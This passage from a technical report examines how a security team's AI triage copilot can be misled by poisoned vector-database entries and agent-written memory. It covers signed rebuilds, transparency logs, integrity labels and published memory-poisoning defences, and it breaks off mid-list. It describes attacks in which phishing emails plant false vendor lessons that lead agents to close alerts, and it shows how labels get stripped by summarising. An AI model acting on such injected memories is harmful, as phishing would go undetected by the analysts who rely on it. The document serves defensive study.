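An attacker needs access to the database to tamper with it directly, so the most useful measures are the ones companies already apply to other databases. Orca Security puts authentication first and names ChromaDB among the products that provide it, but according to Chroma's own guide, current versions do not. A SOC that uses Chroma therefore needs a proxy that checks credentials, and should send a test request that bypasses the proxy to confirm that it is refused.

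Authentication can fail, as it did in Milvus, so the network should also block connections from everything except the copilot's servers and the program that adds entries. Firewall rules have to cover management ports too, since one of the Milvus flaws gave access through such a port. Isolation would have limited the use of both Milvus flaws and Chroma's late credential check to people who already had access inside the company, though it would not have fixed them.

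Separate credentials for reading and writing reduce the damage when a key leaks. A copilot that answers questions needs only to search, so its key can be read-only, while the program that adds entries holds the write key on another machine. AnythingLLM leaked a key that allowed both reading and writing. A read-only key would still have exposed the documents, but an attacker could not have used it to change them.

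The database must enforce the separation, and some databases do so only partly. In a related advisory on Chroma's Python server, HiddenLayer (2026) found that permission checks covered the action a user requested but not the tenant, database or collection. A read-only user would stay read-only, but a user with permission to write to one team's lessons could write to every team's. A SOC can test the separation by trying to write with the read key and trying to change another team's collection with a valid write key. If the second attempt succeeds, the teams need separate servers.

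These measures keep most intruders out, but they don't repair a store that one has already changed. For that, the SOC can rebuild the index from signed text:

1. Keep the signed texts, and a signed list of them, where the database's credentials give no access.
2. On a machine that the intruder could not reach, check the list and every signature, and set aside any text that fails.
3. Compute new vectors from the texts, with a new codebook if the database compresses them.
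4. Build a new index and compare its entries with those in the old one.
5. Switch the copilot to the new index and keep the old one offline as evidence.

The rebuild removes entries the intruder added, restores those they deleted, and replaces altered vectors and any search graph built from them. Restoring an earlier copy of the database is quicker, but that copy may already contain an altered vector that nobody noticed. A rebuild takes about as much computing time as code-level verification, so a SOC with a modest store could run one every night. An altered vector would then last at most a day, unless the intruder still had access and changed it again.

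Rebuilding the vector database depends on having a signed copy of everything worth keeping. Policy documents and procedures usually exist outside the database, but an agent may write its notes directly into it. Those notes would be lost in the first rebuild unless the SOC signs and exports each one when the agent writes it.

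## Append-only logs and versioned stores

Rebuilding the store from signed text repairs it but doesn't show what the copilot read before the rebuild. For example, an intruder with an analyst's account could add hrtools-courses.com to the training-vendor lesson on Monday, send phishing emails on Tuesday and change the lesson back on Wednesday. By Thursday the text would be correct and its signature valid. To explain Tuesday's verdicts, the SOC would need a history of the store that the intruder could not erase.

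### Four ways to keep a history

An audit log records who added, changed or deleted each entry, and when. It would show the edits on Monday and Wednesday, though not necessarily the entry's wording between them. The database has to produce this log itself, because an application's log doesn't record changes made by anyone who connects to the database directly. The database should send each record to another system at once, or an intruder who controls the database can delete the evidence.

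A versioned store keeps the old text when someone changes an entry, so the SOC can still read it. LanceDB creates a new version of a table with every change and keeps the old versions until a clean-up operation removes them. Qdrant takes snapshots on request, but a change that someone makes and reverses between two snapshots appears in neither.

Write-once storage prevents records from being changed or deleted before a set date. In the governance mode of Amazon's S3 Object Lock, users with a special permission can lift this protection. In compliance mode, even the account's root user can't remove it without closing the account. Because S3 is a file store and not a vector database, a SOC would export its signed texts and audit log there.

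A transparency log is a list of records whose operator regularly publishes a short cryptographic summary of the whole list. Outsiders who keep these summaries can check that nobody has changed or removed earlier records.

| Record | Whom it resists | Who can still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log on a separate system | Analysts and database administrators who want to hide past edits | The administrator of the separate system |
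| Versioned store | Analysts who overwrite or delete entries | The store's administrator, who can purge old versions |
| Write-once storage | Every account the customer controls, including administrators | The storage provider, and anyone who can withhold a record before it arrives |
| Transparency log | The log's own operator, provided outsiders check it | An operator whom nobody checks |

All four will accept a false lesson from a hijacked account and preserve it as well as a true one.

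### Hash chains

A hash chain links each record to the ones before it. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*-th record, H is a hash function and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value, then

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where ‖ means joining two values end to end. Changing record 118 changes *h*₁₁₈ and every later value. A SOC that has kept a copy of the latest value elsewhere can recompute the chain and find the mismatch.

Without that outside copy, the chain offers no protection against someone who controls the log. The formula contains no secret, so an intruder can alter record 118, recompute all the later values and overwrite the old ones. A laptop can do this for a million records in seconds. The intruder can also cut records off the end, and the rest of the chain will still verify. If the SOC sends the latest value to a separate system every hour, the intruder can rewrite undetected only the records added since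 the last copy.

The holder can also keep two chains and show them to different readers. Tulpa's *Witness Service*, documentation for a system in which AI agents exchange messages, describes this risk for the agents' audit logs. Its remedy is an independent service that records the agents' events in its own log without seeing the content of their messages.

Checking a single record in a chain is slow. To confirm that record 118 belongs to a chain of a million, a verifier needs the 999,882 records that follow it.

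### Merkle trees and their two proofs

A Merkle tree greatly reduces the work of such a check by hashing the records in pairs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the version that many transparency logs use. Each record *d* has a leaf hash, H(0x00 ‖ *d*), and each pair of neighbouring hashes has a parent, H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), up to a single hash at the top, called the root. The different first bytes prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record.

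With seven records, whose leaf hashes are L1 to L7, the tree looks like this:

- A is the parent of L1 and L2, B of L3 and L4, and C of L5 and L6.
- D is the parent of A and B, and E is the parent of C and L7.
- The root is the parent of D and E.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. Suppose the hrtools.com lesson is the fourth record and the verifier already has the root. The log supplies the hashes L3, A and E. The verifier hashes the lesson to get L4, then combines L3 with L4 to get B, A with B to get D, and D with E to get a root. If this matches the root it already had, the lesson is in the log.

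The proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree. A million records need log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 levels, which rounds up to 20, so the proof has 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total. A list of all million leaf hashes would take 32 megabytes.

A consistency proof shows that an older log is the beginning of a newer one. When the log had three records, its root was the parent of A and L3. To show that the seven-record log extends it, the operator supplies L3, L4, A and E. The verifier combines A with L3 and checks that the result matches the old root. It then computes B from L3 and L4, D from A and B, and the new root from D and E. Since the same A and L3 lead to both roots, nobody has altered, removed or reordered the first three records. For a log of *n* records, the proof needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, which is 21 for a million records.

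The operator signs each root together with the number of records, and the signed pair is called a tree head. Anyone who has saved one tree head can demand a consistency proof for the next. If the intruder persuades the operator to erase Monday's edit, the operator cannot produce a valid proof for anyone who saved a tree head after the edit.

### Split views and witnesses

An operator can still maintain two separate trees. The copilot's verifier might read a tree in which the lesson includes hrtools-courses.com, while the SOC's auditor reads one without Monday's edit. Both trees are append-only, so all the proofs in each are valid. Only comparing tree heads from the two reveals this split view.

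A witness is an independent party that makes this comparison routine. It remembers the last tree head it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new one, the witness checks the consistency proof before adding its own signature. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets readers require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof. Witnesses do not inspect the records, so a SOC could use outside witnesses without showing them its lessons, but a witness will also sign a tree head that covers a false lesson.

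The size of the quorum matters. Suppose readers require *N* signatures from a fixed set of *M* witnesses. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting trees, whereas a dishonest one can sign both. For both trees to reach *N* signatures, the operator needs at least

2*N* − *M*

dishonest witnesses. With three of five, one is enough. With four of five, the operator needs three, but the log stops being usable when two witnesses are offline.

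The formula also assumes that all readers rely on the same set of witnesses. A message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, points out that if the client and the monitor trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can show each a different tree. Software bugs can also cause miscounts. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a verifier that could require several independent logs but counted verified records instead of separate logs, so one compromised log could satisfy the requirement.

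Few witnesses exist. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports 15 dedicated devices with custodians around the world. One team, TrustFabric, operates the network, and the post calls for more independent organisations. An earlier network monitored logs of Go software packages, software signatures, Android releases and firmware. Using witnesses for a log of a company's security lessons would be new.

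### Certificate Transparency

Website certificates are where transparency logs have had their largest test. A certificate states that a particular public key belongs to a particular website, and a certificate authority signs it. Browsers trust many authorities, and each can issue a certificate for any site, so an attacker who deceives or controls one of them can impersonate a bank. Certificate Transparency makes the issued certificates public:

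1. The authority submits the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that arrives without enough of these promises.
4. Monitors download every new record and look for certificates that the site's owner did not request.

*CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chrome, Safari and Brave all require the timestamps and that 13 organisations run monitors. A security copilot could use the same arrangement, with the analyst in place of the certificate authority and the retrieval verifier in place of the browser. The refusal in step 3 is essential, and the retrieval verifier must likewise reject unsigned entries.

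Kong and colleagues note that a Certificate Transparency log can still show different clients different versions of its contents (a split view), because nobody has standardised or deployed the proposed protocols for comparing tree heads. Browsers compensate by requiring timestamps from multiple logs, typically two, but the certificate authority chooses which approved logs to use. Kong and colleagues propose that monitors jointly sign one agreed view of each log. Their prototype supported 32 monitors and tolerated up to eight faulty ones.

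The promise in step 2 also creates a delay. Laurie and colleagues calculate that someone can use a bad certificate for up to twice the promised period before auditors can see it. That would be too long for phishing triage, where an attacker needs only a short window. A copilot should therefore require proof that the lesson is already in the log.

The main limitation of a log is that it does not prevent a bad write and reveals one only if someone looks. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service that Cloudflare runs. Cloudflare operates transparency logs itself, but its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that it learned of the certificates from outside reports. It also says that Cloudflare has no evidence of anyone exploiting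 them. Cloudflare admitted, as quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, that its alerts did not work for certificates issued to numerical addresses and that it had not filtered the large number of notifications well enough.

Cloudflare reports in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that more than 650,000 customer domains use its alerts, but that many alerts concerned routine certificates it had issued for those same customers. A SOC that alerts on every change to its store would probably also get many alerts about routine changes. It could compare the log with its list of approved changes and report only the writes that match none of them.

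### A general standard for signed statements

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, extended this approach beyond certificates in June. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. Its examples come from software supply chains, but a statement can concern anything. The hrtools.com lesson would pass through it as follows:

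1. The analyst signs the lesson, and the signed header names the analyst as issuer and lesson 118 as subject.
2. The transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which might accept lessons only from members of the SOC.
3. The service adds the statement to its log and then issues a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.
4. The store keeps the receipt beside the lesson, and the retrieval verifier checks it without having to contact the service.

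SCITT removes the delay in Certificate Transparency because the service may release a receipt only after it has registered the statement. SCITT also requires the operator to register the policy in the same log, so an intruder who changes the policy to admit outsiders' lessons leaves a record of the change.

Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only that an issuer made a statement, which may be false. A receipt also doesn't prove that the statement is the latest one. When the vendor's domain lapses, the analyst can register a correction with the same issuer and subject, but the old lesson's receipt remains valid. SCITT does not require services to prove that no newer statement exists, so the verifier has to search for one or store the latest version number, as Feretzakis and Papaspyridis's verifier does for knowledge packs.

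### TrustRAG: a blockchain for retrieved documents

A blockchain is an append-only log that several parties maintain by agreeing on each addition. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, August 2026) proposes using one to record documents and expert opinions of them. The documents themselves stay in an ordinary store. For each document, the chain holds an identifier, the owner, a hash of the content and a hash of the embedding.

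Registered experts then score the document from 0 to 10. Each expert submits the score in a hidden form, with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Here it shows that the expert is registered, has not already scored this document in the same round, and gave a score within the range. A committee of four computers, any three of which are enough, adds up the hidden scores and publishes only the total *S*. With *n* experts, the document's credibility is

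*w* = *S* / (10*n*).

If five experts give a lesson a total of 40 points, its credibility *w* is 0.8. The retriever ranks lessons by α · similarity + β · *w*, where α and β are fixed weights. The formula sets no minimum for *w*, so a poorly rated lesson can still reach the model if it matches the query closely enough.

On a laptop, an expert's proof took 0.87 seconds with room for 256 experts and 1.62 seconds with room for about a million. A second proof system needed 5 to 10 seconds. Adding up the votes took about 1.12 seconds whether there were 20, 50 or 100, and nearly all of that time went to the committee's joint signature. Without the signature, this step took 2.4 milliseconds, but the chain could no longer detect an unauthorised total.

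If five experts scored 1,000 lessons, the proofs would take about 72 minutes of computing. At two minutes per reading, the experts would need 167 hours in total. The experts' time would therefore be the main burden for a SOC, and Liu and colleagues did not measure it. They timed the components separately on a simulated chain, which leaves out network delays. They did not test whether the scores keep poisoned documents out of answers.

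The trust assumptions are demanding because the fraction of dishonest experts and committee members must stay below a threshold, and the verifier and the retrieval service must agree in advance on which chains to consult. Liu and colleagues say that a high score means the experts approved the content, not that it is true, and that the system detects tampering but does not prevent it. Similarly, a matching embedding hash shows that the stored vector has not changed since registration, but not that it was correct when registered.

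TrustRAG is designed for data from organisations that do not trust one another, such as separate hospitals. Companies that share threat intelligence might be in the same position. A single SOC needs fewer resources to detect an operator who alters past entries, because it can use a Merkle tree and a few outside witnesses.

### Deletion, secrets and volume

Lessons and tickets contain names, email addresses and details of what employees clicked on. The EU's data protection law lets people demand, with exceptions, that a company erase their personal data. A company cannot erase that data from an append-only log of full texts, or from write-once storage before its retention date passes.

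The usual compromise is to log a hash and keep the text in a store that allows deletion. SCITT supports this for large or sensitive statements. A plain hash does not hide short text well, because anyone can hash a list of employees' addresses and look for a match. The SOC should therefore hash the text together with a long random value, and delete both the text and the value when it erases the entry. It can also encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy the key when the entry has to be erased. The remaining hash or ciphertext may still count as personal data, a legal question that the SOC has to settle before it starts the log.

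Deleting a lesson's text also weakens the history, because the log can then show that lesson 118 existed in May but not what it contained. A SOC could keep the texts for as long as it expects to investigate past verdicts, and set the write-once retention period no longer than that.

Even if a log contains no texts, its receipts can disclose its length. Steele, Birkholz and colleagues warn of this in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, which defines the receipt format that SCITT uses. If a SOC logged only its lessons about which alerts the copilot should ignore, a leaked receipt would show roughly how many of those lessons it had.

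Secrets are a more urgent problem. If an analyst pastes an access token into a lesson and the log stores the full text, the SOC can't remove the token and has to replace it. Outsiders can also get offensive or illegal material into the log, for instance by putting it in an email that triggers an alert. Sigsum's design notes recommend storing as little metadata as possible for this reason. A SOC should filter out secrets before writing to the log, not only before writing to the store.

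Storage is unlikely to be a serious obstacle. A store with 10,000 changes a day, at one kilobyte per record, would produce about 3.7 gigabytes a year. Public certificate logs have a much heavier load, and Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* describes constant trouble with their databases and storage limits. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, draft of July 2026) proposes building the logging into the certificates to reduce the overhead.

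Most of a SOC's records would probably come from agents that save notes after each alert. The SOC could register each analyst's lesson separately, but collect the agents' notes in its own Merkle tree each day and register only the root. Anyone could later prove that a particular note was in the tree. Until the root is registered, however, the notes would have no receipt, so the copilot would have to either wait or use notes that an intruder could still change without leaving a trace in the log.

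## Keeping agent-written memory apart from human-written knowledge

A log receipt can prove that a triage agent wrote a note, but the copilot that later retrieves the note may receive only its text. Suppose an attacker sends a phishing email claiming that the training vendor has moved its courses to hrtools-courses.com. The agent summarises the email and saves "Training vendor now also uses hrtools-courses.com". When the copilot retrieves this note, the note appears beside the analysts' lessons and looks like one of them.

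Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) note in *ClawMMU* that after several summaries, a poisoned entry reads like the agent's own notes. According to Lin and colleagues, an agent that condenses a poisoned entry into a general lesson may also in effect give it higher retrieval priority and more apparent authority. A SOC therefore needs to put agent-written entries in a separate class when the agent writes them, while the program that stores them still has a record of what the agent has read.

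### Biba's rules and the low-water mark

The standard model for this separation comes from Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation, who described several integrity policies for military computers in 1977. Every program and every piece of data has an integrity level. Under the strict policy, a program may read only data at its own level or above, and may write only to data at its own level or below. This prevents lower-integrity data from corrupting higher-integrity data, because no program can read the first and write to the second.

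A triage agent can't work under the strict policy, because it has to read phishing emails and also write notes that people rely on. Biba's low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but lowers the program to the level of the worst data it has read. For a new entry, this gives

level(entry) = min(level(author), level(input 1), …, level(input *n*)).

Suppose a SOC assigns level 3 to an approved runbook (a written procedure for handling incidents), 2 to an analyst's note, 1 to the agent and 0 to anything from outside.

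| What the agent has read | Calculation | Level of its note |
|---|---|---|
| Runbook | min(1, 3) | 1 |
| Runbook and analyst's note | min(1, 3, 2) | 1 |
| Runbook, analyst's note and hostile email | min(1, 3, 2, 0) | 0 |

The third note gets level 0 even if it only paraphrases the runbook. A finer rule would have to trace each statement in the note to the input it came from, and *Kairos* (2026) calls tracking individual values through a language model an open problem. *Kairos* gives whatever an agent writes the merged labels of everything the agent read beforehand. Hu and colleagues use a stricter rule that also counts the model itself as an input at the lowest level, because injected text can steer what it writes, so all three notes would get level 0.

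The same reasoning limits what the agent may do. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Biba's model implies that an agent that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise a high-integrity action.

The main drawback, which Biba recognized, is that a program whose integrity level can only fall eventually can't write what it needs to, and the only recovery is to restart it. A SOC can easily restart an agent by giving each alert a fresh session, so that a hostile email lowers the level of only the notes on its own alert. But loading old level 0 notes at the start of every session would put the agent at level 0 each time.

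In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces performance on harmless tasks. They used Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a planted email later makes an assistant send private data to an attacker. One of its standard defences blocks outgoing messages once the session has read anything untrusted. With that defence, four models with memory averaged 25% to 67% across seven kinds of harmless task, compared with 34% to 99% without it. In every configuration, they failed at least one kind of task completely.

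Nearly everything a triage agent writes ends up at the lowest trust level, so separation is practical only with a step that promotes entries to a higher level. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) tested a system called TMA-NM with and without promotion. Without promotion, the system still blocked every attack, but it completed only 77% of legitimate tasks, down from 96%.

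### Stores, namespaces and labels

The simplest way to separate the two is to give agents their own database. The agents' key can't write to the analysts' database, and an entry's location serves as the label for its source, so a summariser can't drop the label from the text. The copilot then has to search both databases, and a program that merges the results can lose the distinction.

Namespaces are separate areas within one database, each with its own credentials. They are easier to search together than separate databases, but they work only if the database checks the namespace on every write, which Chroma's Python server did not do.

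A third form keeps all entries together and uses labels to decide which ones each request may retrieve. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) splits stored text into single claims and sorts them into five kinds, ranked by how much they would bind the agent: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. Each claim is labeled with its kind, based on its content, and its authority, which is the strongest kind its source may establish. The system treats the claim as the lower-ranked of the two. A third label, scope, records whose affairs the source has authority over.

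If a phishing email claims that the SOC has approved hrtools-courses.com, the claim is a permission in kind but has only the authority of a description. The copilot can retrieve it to answer "What did the email say about the vendor?" but not "Which domains have we approved?" The system filters before it ranks, as Sharma's does.

A language model decides which kind of claim each request needs by reading only the request. This is a weakness in phishing triage because the attacker writes much of the request. A SOC could avoid it by setting the required kind of claim in code for each type of alert.

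Li and colleagues tested SAFE-Mem with four models on the benchmark that Dash and colleagues built. They counted the attack as successful if an answer endorsed the injected memory or acted on it. Recall is the share of cases in which the agent could later repeat something the user had asked it to remember.

| Defence | Attack success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11–50% | 72–80% |
| TMA-NM | 0.5–2.7% | 2–10% |
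| SAFE-Mem | 1.5–6.2% | 83–86% |

Louck, by contrast, reports that TMA-NM blocked no legitimate actions. The two results probably differ because Louck's design restricts only actions and lets untrusted memory inform answers, whereas this test scored answers. They also show that how much legitimate use separation blocks depends heavily on where a system enforces it. A rule that bars an entry from every use because of its source can discard most of what users asked the agent to keep.

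### From candidate to trusted memory

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, propose a stricter design to stop malicious text that spreads from agent to agent. Summaries, agents' notes, tool output and outside content may enter only a candidate store, which no agent loads automatically. A candidate *c* moves to trusted memory exactly when

Schema(*c*) ∧ SourceAllowed(*c*) ∧ ScopeAllowed(*c*) ∧ Auth(*c*) ≤ *A*ₘₐₓ ∧ TTL(*c*) ≤ *T*ₘₐₓ,

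where ∧ means "and". The candidate must fit an approved record type, come from an allowed source and apply to an allowed scope. Its authority and its lifetime must both stay below fixed limits. The model may propose a candidate but can't authorise its promotion, and the program around the model sets the rules.

The record types provide much of the protection. The program rejects free-form instructions for the future, tool permissions, policy changes and executable commands because they fit none of these types. When an agent loads trusted memory, it receives a fixed selection of fields and never the candidate's original text.

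A typed record could hold the vendor's name, the domain hrtools.com and an expiry date. The lesson that mail from this domain "is not phishing" would not qualify, because it is a rule about future verdicts. An administrator would have to put such a rule in a separate, sealed configuration that agents can't change. Zha and Wang accept the loss of free-form memory in exchange for safety. For a SOC this loss is serious, since the reasons behind a verdict are often the most useful part of a lesson.

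A false domain still fits, as it does in a restricted feedback form, so the source test has to keep it out. The formula doesn't require a person to check anything, so if a SOC lists its triage agent as an allowed source, a false note about hrtools-courses.com can pass every test.

Zha and Wang applied this design, together with three other controls, to one of the three agent systems they studied. The four controls together blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated without disrupting the agents' ordinary work. They have not yet published how much delay the controls add. One of the other controls restricts an agent that has read untrusted text to low-risk work, which they say includes classification. Treating classification as low-risk doesn't suit alert triage, because classifying an alert as a false alarm can close it.

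Louck bases promotion on corroboration instead of record types. An action based on an untrusted entry may go ahead if two independent trusted parties support the relevant value, or if the user approves that specific action. For a change of vendor domain, the parties might be the purchasing system and the signed contract. Several web pages that repeat the new domain don't count, nor does an agent's summary of them. However, independence is hard to judge from outside. If a clerk updated the purchasing system from the same forged email that led to the untrusted entry, the purchasing record isn't independent support.

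### What PerMIT proves

PerMIT hides untrusted memory from the protected agent, which plans the work and calls the tools, until a person or a verifying model approves its release. A quarantined reader, a model with no tools, searches the untrusted store, and the protected agent receives only a handle, an identifier that reveals nothing about the content. Before the content is released, a gate shows the person or verifying model the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction. Approval creates a new trusted copy and leaves the original untrusted.

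Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement:

- **Action Integrity.** Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved, byte for byte, for that tool.
- **Reasoning Integrity.** Take two runs with the same typed input, the same starting state and the same random choices, but different untrusted content. If the gate displayed the same things and received the same decisions in both, the protected agent behaved identically in both. Hidden text therefore has no influence beyond what the gate displayed.

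The proof checker Lean has verified the core of both theorems for a single user and for runs of any length. The theorems assume that the system labels content by its true source, that stored blocks never change and that the gate displays content faithfully. Action Integrity also assumes that a user who accepts a value intends it for that tool. The theorems do not cover a compromised surrounding program or show that an approved value is true.

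For a security copilot, the second theorem matters more. A call that closes an alert may contain only the alert's number, which is correct whatever the email says. Action Integrity can therefore hold even when the agent closes an alert that should stay open. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in ClawMMU, which checks the values in a tool call but not the model's decision to make it.

Reasoning Integrity does protect that decision, because the protected agent can't read the email until someone releases it. But a phishing agent can hardly judge an email without its content, so someone would have to approve a release for almost every alert. A verifying model could approve releases automatically, but the theorems don't establish that its approvals are right.

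Approvals can also remain valid after the facts behind them change. PerMIT lets a user reuse an approval of an exact value for a particular tool, without limiting the approval to a time or task. An approval of hrtools.com would therefore still apply after the domain was sold, just as a signature would.

### What PerMIT's experiments found

On Trojan Hippo, no attack succeeded against any of four models when a verifying model operated the gate. But the benchmark has only 20 test cases for each memory system, so the true success rate could still be above 10%. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, resisted every attack even without a defence. When Jiang and colleagues set the gate to accept everything, the attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases, so much of the protection came from other parts of the system.

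The verifying models wrongly rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests, depending on the combination of models. The larger of two small verifiers wasn't consistently better. Jiang and colleagues counted requests in 120 harmless checks, and the gate received about one per check. At that rate, an analyst operating the gate for a busy alert queue would have little time for anything else, though the study did not measure how much time people would need.

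PerMIT tries to reduce this burden by sharing approvals. Once enough users have approved an entry for a tool, others can use it without a new check. In tests with up to 90 agents and a threshold of ten approvals, none of the 12 planted entries reached the threshold. However, filtering lowered scores on new tasks. With 90 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88% with unfiltered shared knowledge, 80% with the filtered version and 65% with no shared knowledge.

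The tested settings require 20 further approvals to clear a disputed entry, so a SOC with a dozen analysts is too small to use them. The risk also rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, as colleagues with the same training might.

### Labels lost in summarising

A label helps only while it stays with the entry. Louck identifies three ways attackers can remove it: the agent rewrites the text as its own note, a trusted tool repeats the text, or several planted copies appear to confirm each other.

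Some defences assess an entry by its recorded links to earlier entries, and summarising can break those links. In Louck's tests, a version that trusted entries with unclear links let 78% of the attacks succeed after summarising. A stricter version stopped those attacks but also blocked every legitimate action whose links were unclear. It still let 74% of attacks succeed when a trusted tool had repeated the attacker's text.

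The remedy is to keep the label outside the text, in a record that the model can't edit. Louck tested this with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites and merges entries. The attacks succeeded in half of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it. The defence depends on the program assigning the right label at the start. If the program labels a compromised tool as trusted, it will also label that tool's output as trusted.

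Ordinary bugs can also lose a label. Jiang and colleagues investigated four attacks that succeeded even though the Trojan Hippo defence should have blocked the outgoing messages. The email search tool had marked the session as untrusted in one record, but the check on outgoing messages read a different record, which still listed the session as trusted. A SOC can test for this by planting a harmless marked phrase in an email and checking the label on every note and summary that later contains it.

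Large summaries are a problem even when the labels work, because a single note from a hostile email drops a summary of 50 notes to level 0. Summarising each class separately avoids this. Li and colleagues do something similar. When a user asks the agent to remember something, the model extracts claims from the user's own sentences without seeing any outside text.

### Text that passes through people

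If an analyst copies the agent's note about hrtools-courses.com into the feedback form, the form records the analyst as the author, and the note rises from level 0 to level 2 even though nobody decided to promote it. SAFE-Mem would probably have the same problem, because it gives every sentence in a user's own message that user's authority.

PerMIT treats typed text as trusted and pasted text as untrusted. This catches the copied note if the form can distinguish pasting from typing, but not if the analyst retypes the sentence. A SOC could also compare each new lesson with recent agent notes and ask the analyst about close matches. If the analyst checked the domain independently, the form should record how.

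An agent that drafts text for a person to sign raises a similar problem. Microsoft's phishing agent does this when it turns an analyst's reason into a lesson. Under the low-water-mark rule, the draft is an input, so the lesson starts at the agent's integrity level or below. The analyst then promotes it by signing, but the promotion is reliable only if the analyst reads the draft carefully. An analyst who wrote "hrtools.com is our training vendor" might not notice that the draft widened this to "training vendors".

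The record should therefore name the agent as drafter and the analyst as approver, and keep the analyst's original words beside the lesson. Approval can also be narrower than the draft. In SAFE-Mem, a request to keep something from a document promotes only the claims it refers to, and only to the kind the user asked for. An analyst could promote a domain from an email without promoting the email's remark that the usual sender checks may fail.

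### Labels in the prompt

Some systems also show the label to the model. SAFE-Mem wraps each retrieved entry in a marker that gives its level. If models reliably respected such markers, a SOC could give the copilot every entry and let it decide how much to rely on each one.

The available results don't support relying on this. In tests by Dash and colleagues, many attacks reached memory even though hostile emails, chats and web pages came in blocks labelled untrusted. The overall rates include other kinds of input, so they don't isolate the label's effect. Li and colleagues also tested documents that only suggested something about the user. Agents with SAFE-Mem didn't assert the suggestion in about half the cases, compared with 35% to 46% without any defence. That improvement came from filtering and markers together.

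A marker works only if the model heeds it, but a program outside the model can enforce some of the same restrictions. SAFE-Mem blocks a tool call if an identifier in it, such as an email address, comes only from entries below the required level. This would stop a copilot from adding hrtools-courses.com to an allowlist based on an agent's note, but the copilot could still close an alert based on that note, because the alert's number comes from elsewhere.

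For that case, a SOC could run the triage twice, with and without the agent-written notes. If only the run with the notes produces a false-alarm verdict, the alert stays open for an analyst. This doubles the model's work, and to estimate how many extra alerts its analysts would receive, the SOC would have to measure how often harmless notes change a verdict.

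## Reviewing suppressions and knowledge changes proposed by AI

Agents can now propose suppression rules, which hide or close every alert that matches a pattern, often before anyone has examined it. A misleading note from an agent can affect a copilot's verdict, but the copilot still examines the alert. Some SOCs already review changes to detection rules the way programmers review code, and the same process can handle an agent's suppressions and knowledge entries.

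### Detection-as-code

A detection rule is a query that searches logs for suspicious activity and raises an alert when it finds any. *Applying software engineering discipline to threat detection* (2026) describes a post-mortem in which a team learns that someone edited a rule in the web console six weeks earlier, with no documentation, no review and no way to undo the change. Detection-as-code prevents this by managing rules like software:

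1. The rules are text files in a version-control repository, which records who changed each line and when.
2. To change a rule, the author edits a copy and opens a pull request, which shows the old and new text and asks for approval.
3. Automated tests run on the new version. In the setup that Rapid7's *Scaling engineering detection as code* describes, a rule can't reach production unless it fires on a sample event that should trigger it and ignores one that should not.
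4. A reviewer approves the change and merges it into the main version.
5. A program copies the main version to the production system.

Elastic's threat researchers manage the company's prebuilt rules this way in a public repository, detection-rules. Support for customers' own rules became generally available in 2025, according to Forte and Ignatovych's *The Engineer's Guide to Elastic Detections as Code*. Customers can add tests, and the guide includes one that fails any custom rule without a tag naming the responsible team. A SOC could write a similar test that fails any suppression that lacks an owner or an expiry date. Elastic's reference guide, *Core Component*, also covers keeping exception lists, which hold a rule's exclusions, in the repository.

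A knowledge entry can follow the same path. The hrtools.com lesson would be a text file, which a program would embed and add to the store after the merge. As with the admission checks, the review helps only if nobody can bypass it by editing the store or the console directly.

### Why suppressions need the strictest review

Microsoft says that its phishing agent doesn't classify alerts hidden by suppression rules. If the hrtools.com lesson stops being true, the agent still opens the link, takes a screenshot and records its reasoning, so an analyst who checks the incident can see the fake login page. If a suppression rule covers the same emails, the agent does none of this. The queue gets shorter and the false-positive rate falls, so the rule appears to be working.

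A SOC may have such rules that it didn't write. Microsoft's *New Built-in Alert Tuning Rules optimize your incident and alert queues* (2026) announced that rules for low-severity Office 365 alerts would become active on 5 February unless an administrator opted out. One built-in rule resolves alerts about emails that users report as phishing, which are the alerts the phishing agent is meant to triage. Microsoft tells administrators to disable that rule and any custom rules that resolve the same alert.

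Analysis can continue after an alert is suppressed. According to Microsoft's *Alert policies Defender portal*, a separate automated investigation still runs on alerts that the built-in rules suppress, and an alert becomes active again if the investigation finds something malicious or suspicious. A SOC that writes its own suppressions could run a similar check on the alerts they suppress.

### The vendor lesson as a suppression rule

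*Detection-as-Code Rule Tuning Workflow*, a community runbook, describes an agent that reads closed cases, turns analysts' comments into exclusions and opens pull requests. Applied to the training vendor, the process could work as follows:

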